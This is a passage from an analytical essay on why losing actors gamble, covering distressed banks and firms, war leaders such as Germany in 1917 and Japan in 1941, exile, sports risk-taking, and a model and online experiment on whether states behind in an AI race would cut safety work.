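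The large banks rarely sold the bonds they already had. They were eight or nine times as likely to sell a bond worth more than its book value as one worth less, because selling below book value meant reporting a loss. Silicon Valley Bank had lost about $7 billion on its securities by March 2022, according to a Fortune article that Fuster and colleagues quote. Reporting that loss would have reduced its $16 billion in capital by almost half.

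This is a better explanation for a bank keeping a bad position than for a bank selling its hedges. But a bank could also sell its hedges because it wants to report a profit, without wanting to gamble. Silicon Valley Bank certainly raised the variance of its returns when it was in trouble, and its shareholders stood to gain from that. The evidence doesn't settle whether its managers saw it as a bet.

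### Firms close to bankruptcy

Oil and gas drilling offers an unusually direct test of whether ordinary firms gamble, because American drillers must disclose how much they spend on drilling for new fields (exploratory wells) and on drilling in known ones (development wells). In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2015) studied 184 listed firms from 1997 to 2010. Their exploratory wells failed 26.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for their development wells.

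A desperate driller could also gamble on a new well and get the result in time to save itself, since a well takes between a month and a few months to drill. In 13% of the yearly results, firms found reserves worth ten times what they had spent on exploration.

Drillers in financial trouble explored less, however. On average, firms put 32% of their investment into exploration. That share was about a fifth lower when a firm was in the most indebted quarter of the sample. It was lower by a similar amount in the year before a bankruptcy, although the sample had only 16 bankruptcies.

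A firm that plans to play safe might borrow more for that reason, so Gilje also used the energy price collapses of 1998 and 2008, which no driller controlled. He compared firms that had similar debts beforehand but owned different mixes of oil and gas, so the collapses hurt some more than others. The estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% at the firms hit hardest and from 4% to 18% at the others. The firms hit hardest then cut exploration's share of their investment by about 24 percentage points relative to the others, which is three-quarters of the usual share.

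Andrade and Kaplan (1998) also found no sign of large or unusually risky investments among 31 companies that had got into trouble after deals financed with heavy borrowing. The sample is small, but these firms had enough debt that risk-shifting should have been attractive.

Company pension funds resemble insured banks more closely, because a federal insurer in the United States takes over pension promises that a bankrupt company can't keep. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that the pension funds of companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded plans held more government debt and cash, while those of strong companies with well-funded plans held more shares. Individual companies also moved their pension funds towards safer assets as their condition worsened.

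*Risk shifting in pension investment* reaches a different result by looking at a narrower group. It argues that a company gains from the gamble only if it is in distress and its pension plan is severely short of money. When both conditions hold, pension investment data fit risk-shifting. The effect is weaker in Britain, where riskier plans pay higher insurance premiums.

The best-known evidence that distressed firms gamble is *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer 2008). When the future is very uncertain, a firm usually does well to delay investing until it knows more. In 40 years of data, distressed firms instead invested more when volatility was high, and these investments created less value. This fits a firm that wants variance for its own sake, but Eisdorfer inferred the motive from when firms invested, whereas the drilling study had data on how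 risky their projects were.

Evidence from hurricanes may explain part of the disagreement. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, found that moderately distressed industrial firms moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business after a storm hit them. Severely distressed firms did not, because they had broken the terms of their loans and their creditors had gained a say in what they did. A study of only the firms nearest to bankruptcy would miss the gambling that happens earlier, while managers are still in control.

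### What holds them back

Congress responded to the thrift disaster with a 1991 law that requires supervisors to act before a bank runs out of capital. A bank whose capital falls too low must produce a plan to rebuild it. The bank can't pay dividends, and it can't take deposits through brokers, which would give it money to gamble with. If its capital keeps falling, supervisors are meant to close it while it still has some left, rather than let it stay open as they would under forbearance.

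Right after the law passed, distressed banks rebuilt their capital ratios more than 50% faster than before, relative to healthy banks. But they had already been rebuilding them by 0.6 to 1 percentage point a year before 1991, and the increase in speed had disappeared by 2005. Ben-David and colleagues also got the same results when they excluded banks subject to the restrictions. Early intervention probably helps, partly because banks cut back to avoid it, but it can't fully explain why distressed banks hold back.

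It also depends on supervisors knowing that a bank is in trouble. Reclassifying bonds in 2022 made weak banks look stronger than they were. Granja and colleagues found that banks supervised only by national agencies were less likely to reclassify bonds than banks that state agencies also supervised. Earlier research had found the state agencies more lenient.

Lenders to ordinary firms protect themselves through covenants. These usually set financial tests, such as a ceiling on debt relative to earnings, and few forbid particular gambles. None of the loan agreements in the drilling study limited exploration. When a borrower fails a test, the lender can demand changes or call in the loan. A lender whose loan falls due soon can also decline to renew it, so it doesn't need to foresee every gamble the borrower might take. Among drillers hit hard by the price collapses, cuts in exploration were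 most common at firms with tighter covenants, more bank debt and loans that fell due sooner.

Managers have their own reasons for caution. When a firm goes bankrupt, its chief executive usually loses the job, and much of what they know about that business loses its value. Managers can't spread their careers over many firms the way shareholders can spread their money. Studies have found that American banks controlled by shareholders took more risk than those controlled by managers, which fits the higher failure rate of shareholder-owned thrifts.

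Fear for their careers can also lead managers to take more risk. Managers who expect to lose their jobs unless something changes may choose a risky project because it offers some chance of staying. They are then in the same position as the bank owners with assets of 96, even if their shareholders are not.

The last restraint is the value of the bank's licence, which economists call charter value. A bank that can expect years of good profits would lose them if it failed, even though they aren't listed among its assets. Keeley argued in 1990 that banks with low charter value take more risk, and later studies supported this. In Varraso's (2025) model, weak banks reduce their interest-rate risk to protect future profits, even though deposit insurance gives them an incentive to take more.

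The bank in the earlier example had assets of 110 and debts of 100, so its owners had 10 if they did nothing and an expected 15 if they took the bet. If the licence is worth another 20 as long as the bank survives, doing nothing gives them 30. The bet gives them an even chance of 50 or nothing, which is worth 25 on average, so they refuse it. They would refuse it for any licence worth more than 10.

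At a bank with assets of 96 that supervisors are about to close, the same licence encourages gambling instead. The owners will lose it if they do nothing but keep it if they win the bet, which raises the bet's value to them from 8 to 18. A valuable licence therefore discourages gambling only when the owners can expect to keep it without gambling.

### Which restraints a state lacks

A sovereign state has no outside supervisor that can inspect its books, limit its activities and take it over before it fails. Other states can threaten or attack it, but they have no routine legal power to intervene, and fighting a rival would hurt them as well. Within the state, a legislature, a ruling party or the generals may be able to remove a ruler who is about to gamble, but only if they find out in time and expect the gamble to hurt them too.

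Covenants also constrain a state much less than they constrain a firm. Lenders to a government can refuse new loans or attach conditions to them, but they can rarely take control if the government breaks its promises. Similarly, a country that stops selling chips to a state can limit the compute available for a gamble, but it cannot control how the state uses the chips it already owns.

Rulers also fear for their careers, though a fallen ruler can't find a similar job elsewhere. Just as a bank that gambles risks its licence, a state that gambles risks what it would have kept if it had lost without gambling, such as its independence, territory and trade. These can be worth a great deal, and the fear of losing them would restrain a ruler even without a supervisor or lender.

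The record of distressed banks doesn't automatically apply to states. Banks held back from gambling both before and after 1991, which suggests that their restraint doesn't depend on one set of rules. But even before 1991 they had supervisors, and creditors who could withdraw their money. Restraint in a losing state depends much more on what its ruler still hopes to keep. A ruler who otherwise expects to lose both office and the country's independence can save them only by gambling successfully.

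## What defeat costs a war leader

A state has no insurer, so the country bears the loss if a last offensive fails. Its ruler may still have reason to order one that is a bad bet on average. If even a modest defeat would ruin the ruler, soldiers and taxpayers bear any further losses, as the insurer does for a bank's owners.

Most losers stop fighting well before total defeat. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without a total military victory for either side. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, puts the median length of a war at about four months. But the 10% of wars that were both long and intense caused 86% of all battle deaths over two centuries.

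### Citizens who judge by results

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain why a ruler might continue a war that the country would be better off ending. Rulers know far more than citizens about the odds in a foreign war. Citizens can't tell whether the decision to fight was sensible when the ruler made it, so they judge it by the outcome and remove rulers who lose. This discourages rulers from starting wars with poor odds, though sometimes a ruler who made a good decision is removed because of bad luck.

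The same rule gives a losing ruler a reason to carry on. Suppose that the country would lose 20 by stopping now, and that citizens will remove the ruler over any loss. Fighting on offers a 20% chance of getting everything back and an 80% chance of losing 50. The average loss is 40, twice the loss from stopping, so citizens who knew the odds would want to stop. But the ruler will certainly lose office by stopping and has a 20% chance of keeping it by fighting on.

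If citizens promised to spare any ruler who stops a war in time, they would also protect a ruler who starts a reckless war and drops it when it goes badly. Citizens who lack the ruler's information can't easily tell whether a war was reckless.

Weisiger doubts that a ruler can keep this up for long in a costly war. Citizens learn from lost battles and casualties what the ruler knew all along, and eventually they ignore the ruler's orders or replace the ruler with someone who will negotiate. Weisiger therefore expects wars that serve only the ruler to be long or intense, but not both. If he is right, Downs and Rocke's account fits a small foreign intervention better than a world war.

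### Which rulers a modest defeat would ruin

A ruler who loses power after a war may also be exiled, imprisoned or killed. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) separates rulers who suffer this from those who only lose power and those who keep it. He then compares democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which are partly repressive and partly open.

A defeated democratic leader usually just leaves office. A dictator can often use repression to survive a moderate defeat, though probably not a disastrous one. Rulers of mixed regimes are worse off than both, because they have repressed people enough to make enemies but not enough to keep those enemies from taking revenge. Goemans finds that they alone are likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous. For them, the value of a safe defeat, *d*, is close to zero.

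These rulers may also raise their demands as the war goes badly. A ruler who won't share power has to reward people for their sacrifices in some other way, such as with land or money taken from the enemy. The longer the war lasts, the larger that reward has to be. Goemans finds that wars in which a mixed regime is losing last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides.

Private information could also explain long wars. Each side knows things about its own strength that the enemy does not, so both may expect to win and refuse to compromise. But fighting tends to correct such mistakes quickly. In 1939 Japanese commanders were confident of beating the Soviet Union in a border war at Nomonhan. A Soviet offensive in August proved them wrong, and by mid-September they had accepted defeat. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information often explains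 prolonged wars poorly, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that enemies in almost constant contact would need years to learn about each other.

The commitment problem is a stronger competing explanation. It arises when two sides could agree on a settlement today, but one of them would later have the power and a reason to break it. Suppose a state expects its rival to overtake it in five years. The rival can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore choose to fight while it is still ahead.

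Weisiger finds that commitment problems produce unusually long and deadly wars, because a declining state needs a victory big enough to stop its decline. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, such a war can end once fighting has destroyed so much that neither side can gain by a surprise attack. By then the losses may exceed the value of what the two sides were fighting over.

Goemans and Weisiger both predict long, bloody wars, so you can't tell from a war's length which of them is right about it. Asking what would have persuaded the losing side to stop is more useful. In Goemans's account, a ruler who fears prison needs a safe retirement, while in Weisiger's, a state that fears decline needs some guarantee of how its rival will behave later.

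Later research looks at blame as well as regime type. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls leaders culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over during it and had political ties to a culpable predecessor. She finds that citizens are willing to punish culpable leaders who lose. Culpable leaders are also more likely than others to get a favourable result, perhaps because they fight harder to avoid punishment. But leaders who start a war may choose one they can win, so this is weak evidence of gambling.

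*War outcomes and leader tenure* adds that blame matters only if someone can remove the leader, and that this varies greatly among countries that aren't democracies. Knowing that a state is an autocracy is therefore not enough to predict what its ruler would do. It helps to know who could depose the ruler and whether they hold the ruler responsible. Only a successor with no ties to the people who began a war can end it and blame them.

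### How large a gamble to take

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models a ruler who can't change the average result of a war but can choose how widely the possible results vary. A general can widen the range by stripping troops from one part of the front to attack at another, or by trying a new weapon.

Let *x* be the result of the war, from 0 for total defeat to 1 for complete victory. The ruler needs the support of more than half of a group of *n* people, and in the simplest case each of them supports the ruler with probability *x*. The ruler's chance of staying in office is then roughly

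N(√*n* × (*x* − ½)),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, as in Merton's formula. The ruler cares only about staying in office. The table applies the formula to a group of 100 people and shows the effect of even bets that leave the average result unchanged.

| Expected result | Chance of staying, no bet | With a bet of 0.1 either way | With a bet of 0.3 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 8% | 42% |
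| 0.4 | 16% | 26% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 92% | 58% |

A ruler who expects a result of 0.7 should refuse both bets. One who expects 0.3 should take the larger bet, because winning the smaller one would raise the result only to 0.4, too low to save most rulers. Whatever their temperament, the same person would be cautious when winning and reckless when losing, because supporters can remove a ruler only once.

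The losing ruler would also accept a bet that made the average result worse. An even bet between 0 and 0.5 averages only 0.25, but it raises the chance of staying in office from 2% to 25%.

The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering better terms than the fighting justifies. If the losing ruler's expected result is 0.3, the best possible bet gives them a 43% chance of staying in office, and a settlement would have to be worth about 0.48 to match that. If both rulers' supporters judge results in the same way, the winning ruler has a 57% chance of staying in office with either the settlement or the gamble.

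Whether the two sides settle depends on which ruler needs the larger share to satisfy supporters and stay in office. If the winning ruler does, they settle. If the losing ruler does, the winner does better to risk a desperate gamble by the loser, even if the winner sees it coming, than to give up enough to prevent it.

The model makes gambling look easier than it is, because it lets rulers choose any bet with the right average. The model also assumes that every removal from office is equally bad. Goemans and Fey note that a ruler who falls after a total defeat may fare much worse than one who falls after a moderate defeat. A ruler who could retire safely after a moderate defeat would have more reason not to gamble than the table suggests.

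### Germany's submarines in 1917

In January 1917 Germany's rulers decided to let submarines sink merchant ships, including neutral ones, around Britain without warning. They expected this to bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey use the decision as their main case, and the rulers left unusually clear records of what they expected.

General Ludendorff, who ran the German army with Field Marshal Hindenburg, thought defeat was inevitable if the war dragged on. German officials told their Austrian allies that they had no prospect of success after 1917. But in December 1916 the navy's chief of staff, Admiral Holtzendorff, predicted that unrestricted submarine warfare would make Britain seek peace within five months, before American help could make much difference.

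They also knew what failure would mean. The German ambassador in Washington warned repeatedly that the United States would fight, and Hindenburg told his colleagues the day before the decision that he expected it to. Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had predicted catastrophe the previous August. When Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where it would be in the autumn if it hadn't used the submarines. They were arguing that the alternative was hopeless, but that didn't show the bet was good.

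The main alternative was a negotiated peace. Germany had offered talks in December, and President Wilson had asked all the warring governments for their terms. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded full restitution, reparations and guarantees, above all the destruction of Prussian militarism. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and that a submarine campaign might follow. They were confident of winning eventually, and preferred to risk the campaign rather than make the concessions that might have prevented it.

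Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's rulers needed a profitable peace to stay in power. They didn't want to share power with the Socialists, the largest party in parliament, and planned instead to reward the population with annexed land and payments from the enemy. Many thought a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. Britain's rulers faced similar pressure from workers but could respond by extending the vote, which they did in 1918.

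Bethmann Hollweg's fear for his career also played a part. He had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. In December a member of parliament wrote in his diary that the chancellor would lose his post unless he gave way. Bethmann Hollweg gave way in January but still lost his post in July.

Private information doesn't explain well why Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. Germany had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and had backed down both times under American pressure, so Britain would have learned little about Germany's determination from a third.

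The commitment problem is a better explanation, but mostly of British behaviour. The German government was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, over the army's objections, and to trade it for the return of German colonies, which were of little military use. If it had mainly feared a future war, it would have kept Belgium as a defence. British leaders, however, didn't trust any peace that left the Prussian officers in charge, so they couldn't offer terms that those officers would accept.

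The German navy made the bet look better than it was by being far too optimistic about how soon the submarine campaign would make Britain give in. The generals may also have been too pessimistic about Germany's prospects without it. Revolution broke out in Russia five weeks after the campaign began, and within a year it had taken Germany's main eastern enemy out of the war, but by then the United States had joined the other side.

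Fear of losing power best explains why a modest peace seemed worthless to Germany's rulers, and overconfidence explains much of the rest. But Britain's terms also threatened the country, so someone who cared only about Germany might have found them hard to accept too. The rulers' fears were only partly right. The Kaiser lost his throne in 1918, but German voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925.

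### Japan and the oil embargo in 1941

Goemans and Fey suggest that the same mechanism may have led Japan to attack the United States, but don't work the case out in detail. The Japanese leaders' recorded arguments were mostly about national decline.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the oil. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan's reserves would last about two years, or 18 months in a war. The United States was also building a much larger navy, so Japan's chances would get worse the longer it waited.

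Nagano said the navy could fight well for about two years, but he couldn't predict what would happen after that and never promised victory. He compared Japan to a patient who would decline without an operation and might die during it. The plan was to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the western Pacific and hold out until the Americans lost the will to fight. Japan's leaders also hoped Germany would defeat Britain.

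On November 1, 1941, Japan's leaders discussed three options: enduring the embargo without going to war, attacking soon, or continuing to negotiate while preparing to attack. The finance and foreign ministers questioned the case for war, then gave way. Japan could also have offered to leave China in return for oil, but General Tojo, who had become prime minister in October, had refused to consider a full withdrawal. He feared that if Japan did nothing, it would become a third-rate power within a few years.

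Japanese leaders had reason to fear for their safety. Army and navy officers had murdered several leading politicians in the 1930s, and the emperor said after the war that vetoing the attack would have set off a coup. But Tojo's predecessor, Prince Konoe, who had wanted to keep negotiating, resigned in October 1941 and came to no harm. Ministers who doubted the plan could have done the same. Official records are unlikely to mention such personal fears, which may therefore have mattered more than the recorded arguments suggest.

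Weisiger treats the Pacific War as a preventive war, one a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A deal was difficult partly because of the commitment problem. If Japan had given up its conquests in exchange for oil, the United States could have cut off the oil again and demanded more, and Japan would have been less able to resist. Fear for the country was therefore enough to make the gamble attractive, even to leaders who could have retired safely.

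But Japan's leaders made two serious mistakes. They undervalued a safe defeat, since Japan became far richer without an empire after 1945 than it had been with one. They also expected the Americans to accept a limited peace after losing the first battles. Weisiger argues that a preventive attack tends to rule out such a peace. A victim that never meant to destroy the attacker doesn't believe the attacker acted out of fear, so it concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and can't be trusted to keep any agreement. The United States demanded unconditional surrender, so the attack on Pearl Harbor helped prevent the settlement that Japan's plan depended on.

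### Exile as a way out

If fear of punishment keeps a ruler fighting, a safe place to retire might end the war sooner. The ruler's opponents can promise him safety if he gives up power, but they can break that promise once he does. This is another commitment problem. Krcmaric (2014), in *The Price of Justice*, argues that exile avoids it by putting the ruler out of his opponents' reach. Idi Amin of Uganda fled as his enemies closed in on the capital in 1979, and lived out his life comfortably in Saudi Arabia.

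Exile became less safe in 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. He was the first former leader arrested abroad for international human rights crimes. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) compared rulers before and after that year, using data from 1960 to 2010. He found that before 1998, rulers whose governments had carried out mass killings of civilians went into exile about as often as other rulers. After 1998, they were about six times less likely to do so.

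Civil wars under such rulers also lasted longer after 1998. Krcmaric's 2014 estimates imply that these wars were about half as likely as others to end at any given time. He found no clear difference before 1998. The exile figures rest on few cases, because few rulers go into exile in any year. Still, the change came at about the time his theory predicts, and the exile rate for other rulers hardly moved.

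A host country's promise of refuge isn't fully reliable either. Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006 under pressure from the United States and others, and a court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had offers of refuge in 2011 but fought until rebels killed him.

Exile is more credible when the host can resist outside pressure. In 2018 Krcmaric named Bashar al-Assad of Syria as a ruler who preferred to cling to power, but Assad fled to Russia when his army collapsed in December 2024. Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands in 1918, and the Dutch government refused to hand him over to the victors. Both men left only when they had nothing left to fight with, so the option of exile did little to shorten their wars.

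Exile does not always end a leader's part in a war. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim (2024) studied 452 rebel leaders and found that 75 of the 91 who went into exile held leadership positions while abroad. Kim also found that rebel leaders responsible for serious crimes were more likely to flee when their home state was more committed to international justice, because its government was less able to offer them amnesty. Legal pressure can therefore push rebels out of a country while discouraging its ruler from leaving.

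Krcmaric points out that the prospect of prosecution gives rulers a reason not to commit atrocities, and that a general promise of safe exile would weaken it. Such a promise would also do little to stop rulers like Japan's in 1941 from gambling, because they feared for their country's position more than their own.

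## How being behind changes risk-taking

A ruler who fears defeat has a motive to gamble, but a gamble helps only if winning it would close the gap. In a technology race, the gap is how long after the leader the laggard expects to finish.

### How much a risky plan helps

Suppose the leader will finish on a known date. The laggard expects to finish some months later, but its actual finish date is normally distributed around the expected one. With an ordinary plan, the standard deviation is 3 months, so the laggard has about a two-in-three chance of finishing within 3 months of its expected date. A risky plan has the same expected date but a standard deviation of 9 months.

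The laggard's chance of finishing first is N(−*L*/σ), where *L* is the expected lag, σ is the standard deviation, and N is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a laggard 6 months behind, the risky plan raises that chance from N(−2), about 2%, to N(−0.67), about 25%.

The last column of the table covers the case where the risky plan also carries some chance of an AI disaster. A disaster leaves the laggard with 0, even if it finishes first. Otherwise, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.3.

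| Expected lag | Chance of finishing first, ordinary plan | With the risky plan | Largest chance of disaster worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 months | 16% | 37% | 26% |
| 6 months | 2% | 25% | 34% |
| 12 months | near 0 | 9% | 18% |
| 24 months | near 0 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

An actor level with its rival gains nothing from a plan with a wider spread of finish dates, because the spread makes a late finish more likely by exactly as much as an early one. The gain is largest for an actor just under 5 months behind. At 24 months behind, even the wider spread rarely makes up the gap. An actor 6 months ahead that adopted the same plan would cut its chance of winning from 98% to 75%.

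The risky plan can be worth choosing even if it is slower on average. A state 6 months behind would improve its chance of finishing first by choosing the plan, even if doing so delayed its expected finish by 11 months.

The last column depends heavily on the value of a safe defeat. If that value is zero instead of 0.3, the laggard should accept up to a 91% chance of disaster when it is 6 months behind, and almost 100% at 24 months. A laggard that far behind has almost no chance of winning with the ordinary plan, so if a safe defeat is also worth nothing, it has almost nothing to lose from a disaster. Being further behind therefore discourages risk-taking only if the laggard would keep something of value after a safe defeat.

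The effect of a lag depends on its size relative to the spread. China's lag of 4 to 8 months in public models looks close to the lag at which gambling is most tempting only because the example uses spreads of 3 and 9 months. With spreads of 12 and 36 months, a laggard 24 months behind would face the same odds as the one 6 months behind in the table.

Uncertainty about when the leader will finish weakens the laggard's motive to gamble. If the leader's finish date were also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6 months, a laggard 6 months behind would finish first 19% of the time with the ordinary plan and 29% of the time with the risky one. The example leaves out how the leader would respond to the laggard's choice, which equilibrium models of an AI race include.

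### Risk-taking in sports

Weightlifters must announce each weight before attempting it, so researchers can observe the risk a lifter chose separately from the lifter's performance. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points.

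Athletes took the most risk in sixth place, where they announced 1.8 kg more than they did in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra weight shrank further down the ranking, and beyond 17th place athletes took no detectably greater risk than leaders did. The study compares the same athlete's choices at different ranks in one competition, so the result doesn't just reflect bolder people ending up in the middle. A simpler estimation method puts the peak at only 0.9 kg, so the size of the effect is less certain than the pattern across ranks.

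The athletes also seem to have responded to what a risk could win them. Medals go to the top three, and among neighbouring ranks, risk differed most between first and second and between third and fourth. Athletes announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when it was the other way round.

This fits the arithmetic well, but a weightlifter has little to lose. Only the best successful lift of each type counts, so a failed attempt usually leaves the score unchanged. A bank's owners are in a similar position, but a state that might cause an AI disaster has much more to lose.

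Biathletes face something like a choice between speed and safety, because skiing hard makes it harder to shoot straight. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) studied 130 World Cup races in which each miss adds to the athlete's time. Athletes who skied one standard deviation faster just before the final round of shooting missed 6% more shots. With one rival no more than five seconds ahead, they skied about 0.2 standard deviations faster than with none. A rival up to five seconds behind had about a quarter of that effect.

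The extra risk was tiny, however. Skiing 0.2 standard deviations faster implies about 1.2% more misses. Men in one championship race missed an average of 0.63 shots in the final round, so a close rival would cause less than one extra miss in a hundred races. Athletes may also ski faster behind someone because of the slipstream, although that wouldn't explain why Gürtler and colleagues found a stronger effect on the fourth lap than on the third.

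Results from other sports are mixed. Jane (2024), in *Interim performance information and risk taking in a tournament*, found that professional basketball players take riskier shots when they are behind. But *Leading-effect, risk-taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* found no evidence that trailing professional teams take more risks. Being behind often makes competitors take more risks, but not reliably enough to predict what a particular competitor will do.

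### Two psychological accounts of threat

The arithmetic assumes that a competitor that is behind works out its chances and acts on them, but people in laboratory contests often don't. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024) found choices that expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, could not explain. They looked more like the choices of people who enjoyed risk and thought only a little way ahead about what their opponent would do.

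Two psychological accounts make opposite predictions about how people respond to a threat. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the first, prospect theory, in 1979. In their account, people judge a result against a reference point, such as what they already have. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

A later version of the theory puts this in a formula, which Nishihata and Otani (2024) use in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*. The value of a result *x*, judged against a reference point *r*, is

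(*x* − *r*)^α for a gain, and −λ(*r* − *x*)^α for a loss.

Here λ is greater than 1 and measures loss aversion, while α is at most 1 and measures how quickly further gains and losses come to matter less. If α is 0.5, a certain loss of 50 has a value of about −7.1λ, while an even chance of losing either 100 or nothing has a value of −5λ, so the person gambles.

The person gambles here because the second 50 hurts less than the first. Loss aversion doesn't make the gamble attractive, since λ multiplies both values equally. It matters more for someone who still holds a position and could lose it. Nishihata and Otani, who treat a bench-press lifter's current rank as the reference point, found that lifters attempted heavier weights when a lower-ranked rival threatened to pass them and when they had a chance to pass someone themselves.

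Applied to states, prospect theory implies that a government's reference point matters as much as how far behind it is. A government used to leading may see second place as a loss and gamble to avoid it, while one that has long been second may see a narrowing gap as a gain and prefer to protect it.

The other account is threat-rigidity, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) set out in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argue that people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, then fall back on what they have practised most. A state threatened by falling behind would therefore stick more firmly to its usual plan rather than try a long shot.

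A rigid response to a threat can still be a risky one. If a government usually builds quickly and deals with problems later, a threat might lead it to do more of that. Concentrated control would also leave fewer people able to stop a ruler who wanted to gamble.

Staw and colleagues based their argument on a review of earlier research, and the limits of the theory are still unclear. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the work that followed and asked researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigidity, and under what conditions. Until they do, psychologists can't predict whether a threatened government will gamble or freeze. The government's past behaviour under pressure is probably a better guide.

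### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the question with people recruited online. They paired participants and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, whatever the rival did.

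The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied faced the same risk, but players who lost faced none.

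The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among lotteries, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups.

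At a maximum risk of 90%, Unsafe was often a poor choice. Over nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe, a player who always chose Unsafe could expect to keep about 12 points, while a player who always chose Safe would earn 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for who took part. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

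The finding in the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from an exploratory analysis, meaning one the researchers chose after seeing the data. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that strong by chance alone, was 0.048 in the full model that accounted for each player's first choice and 0.113 in the full model that didn't. Only the first is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

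The effect also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. In a simpler model with one effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the full models, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The table compares these models with a third, which Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered to test the effect of people's taste for risk.

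| Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe | Full model without first choice | Full model with first choice | Registered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being further ahead, after both chose Safe | lower (p = 0.113) | lower (p = 0.048) | lower (p = 0.064) |
| Rival chose Unsafe last round | higher (p = 0.001) | higher (p = 0.002) | higher (p = 0.057) |
| Player chose Unsafe last round | no clear effect | no clear effect | lower (p < 0.001) |

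The registered model includes a separate general tendency towards Unsafe for each pair, so a habit that two players share is less likely to be counted as one player's reaction to the other. In that model, the effect of the rival's move narrowly misses statistical significance, and a player's own last move is the best predictor of their next one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these results as proof of cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that came before it.

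They also simulated a population of players with four strategies: always playing Safe, always playing Unsafe, and copying the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the three groups, though none of its strategies responded directly to being behind.

### Applying the experiment to states

The experiment gave players who were behind a stronger reason to choose Unsafe than a real state would have. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk. A state that cuts safety work could lose the race and still suffer an AI disaster. Position had only a weak and inconsistent effect even when losers were fully protected, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a strong effect when they aren't.

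It also provides little evidence about long shots or large gaps. The Unsafe option always moved a player forward by the same amount, so it was a faster plan rather than a high-variance one. A player could fall behind by at most half a step per round, so few players were in a position like that of a laggard 24 months behind.

The players were also individuals with a few pounds at stake, deciding alone and unable to negotiate. A government has advisers, rivals at home and far more to lose, and any of these could make it more cautious or more reckless. The experiment is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about states, but not for estimating how often they gamble.

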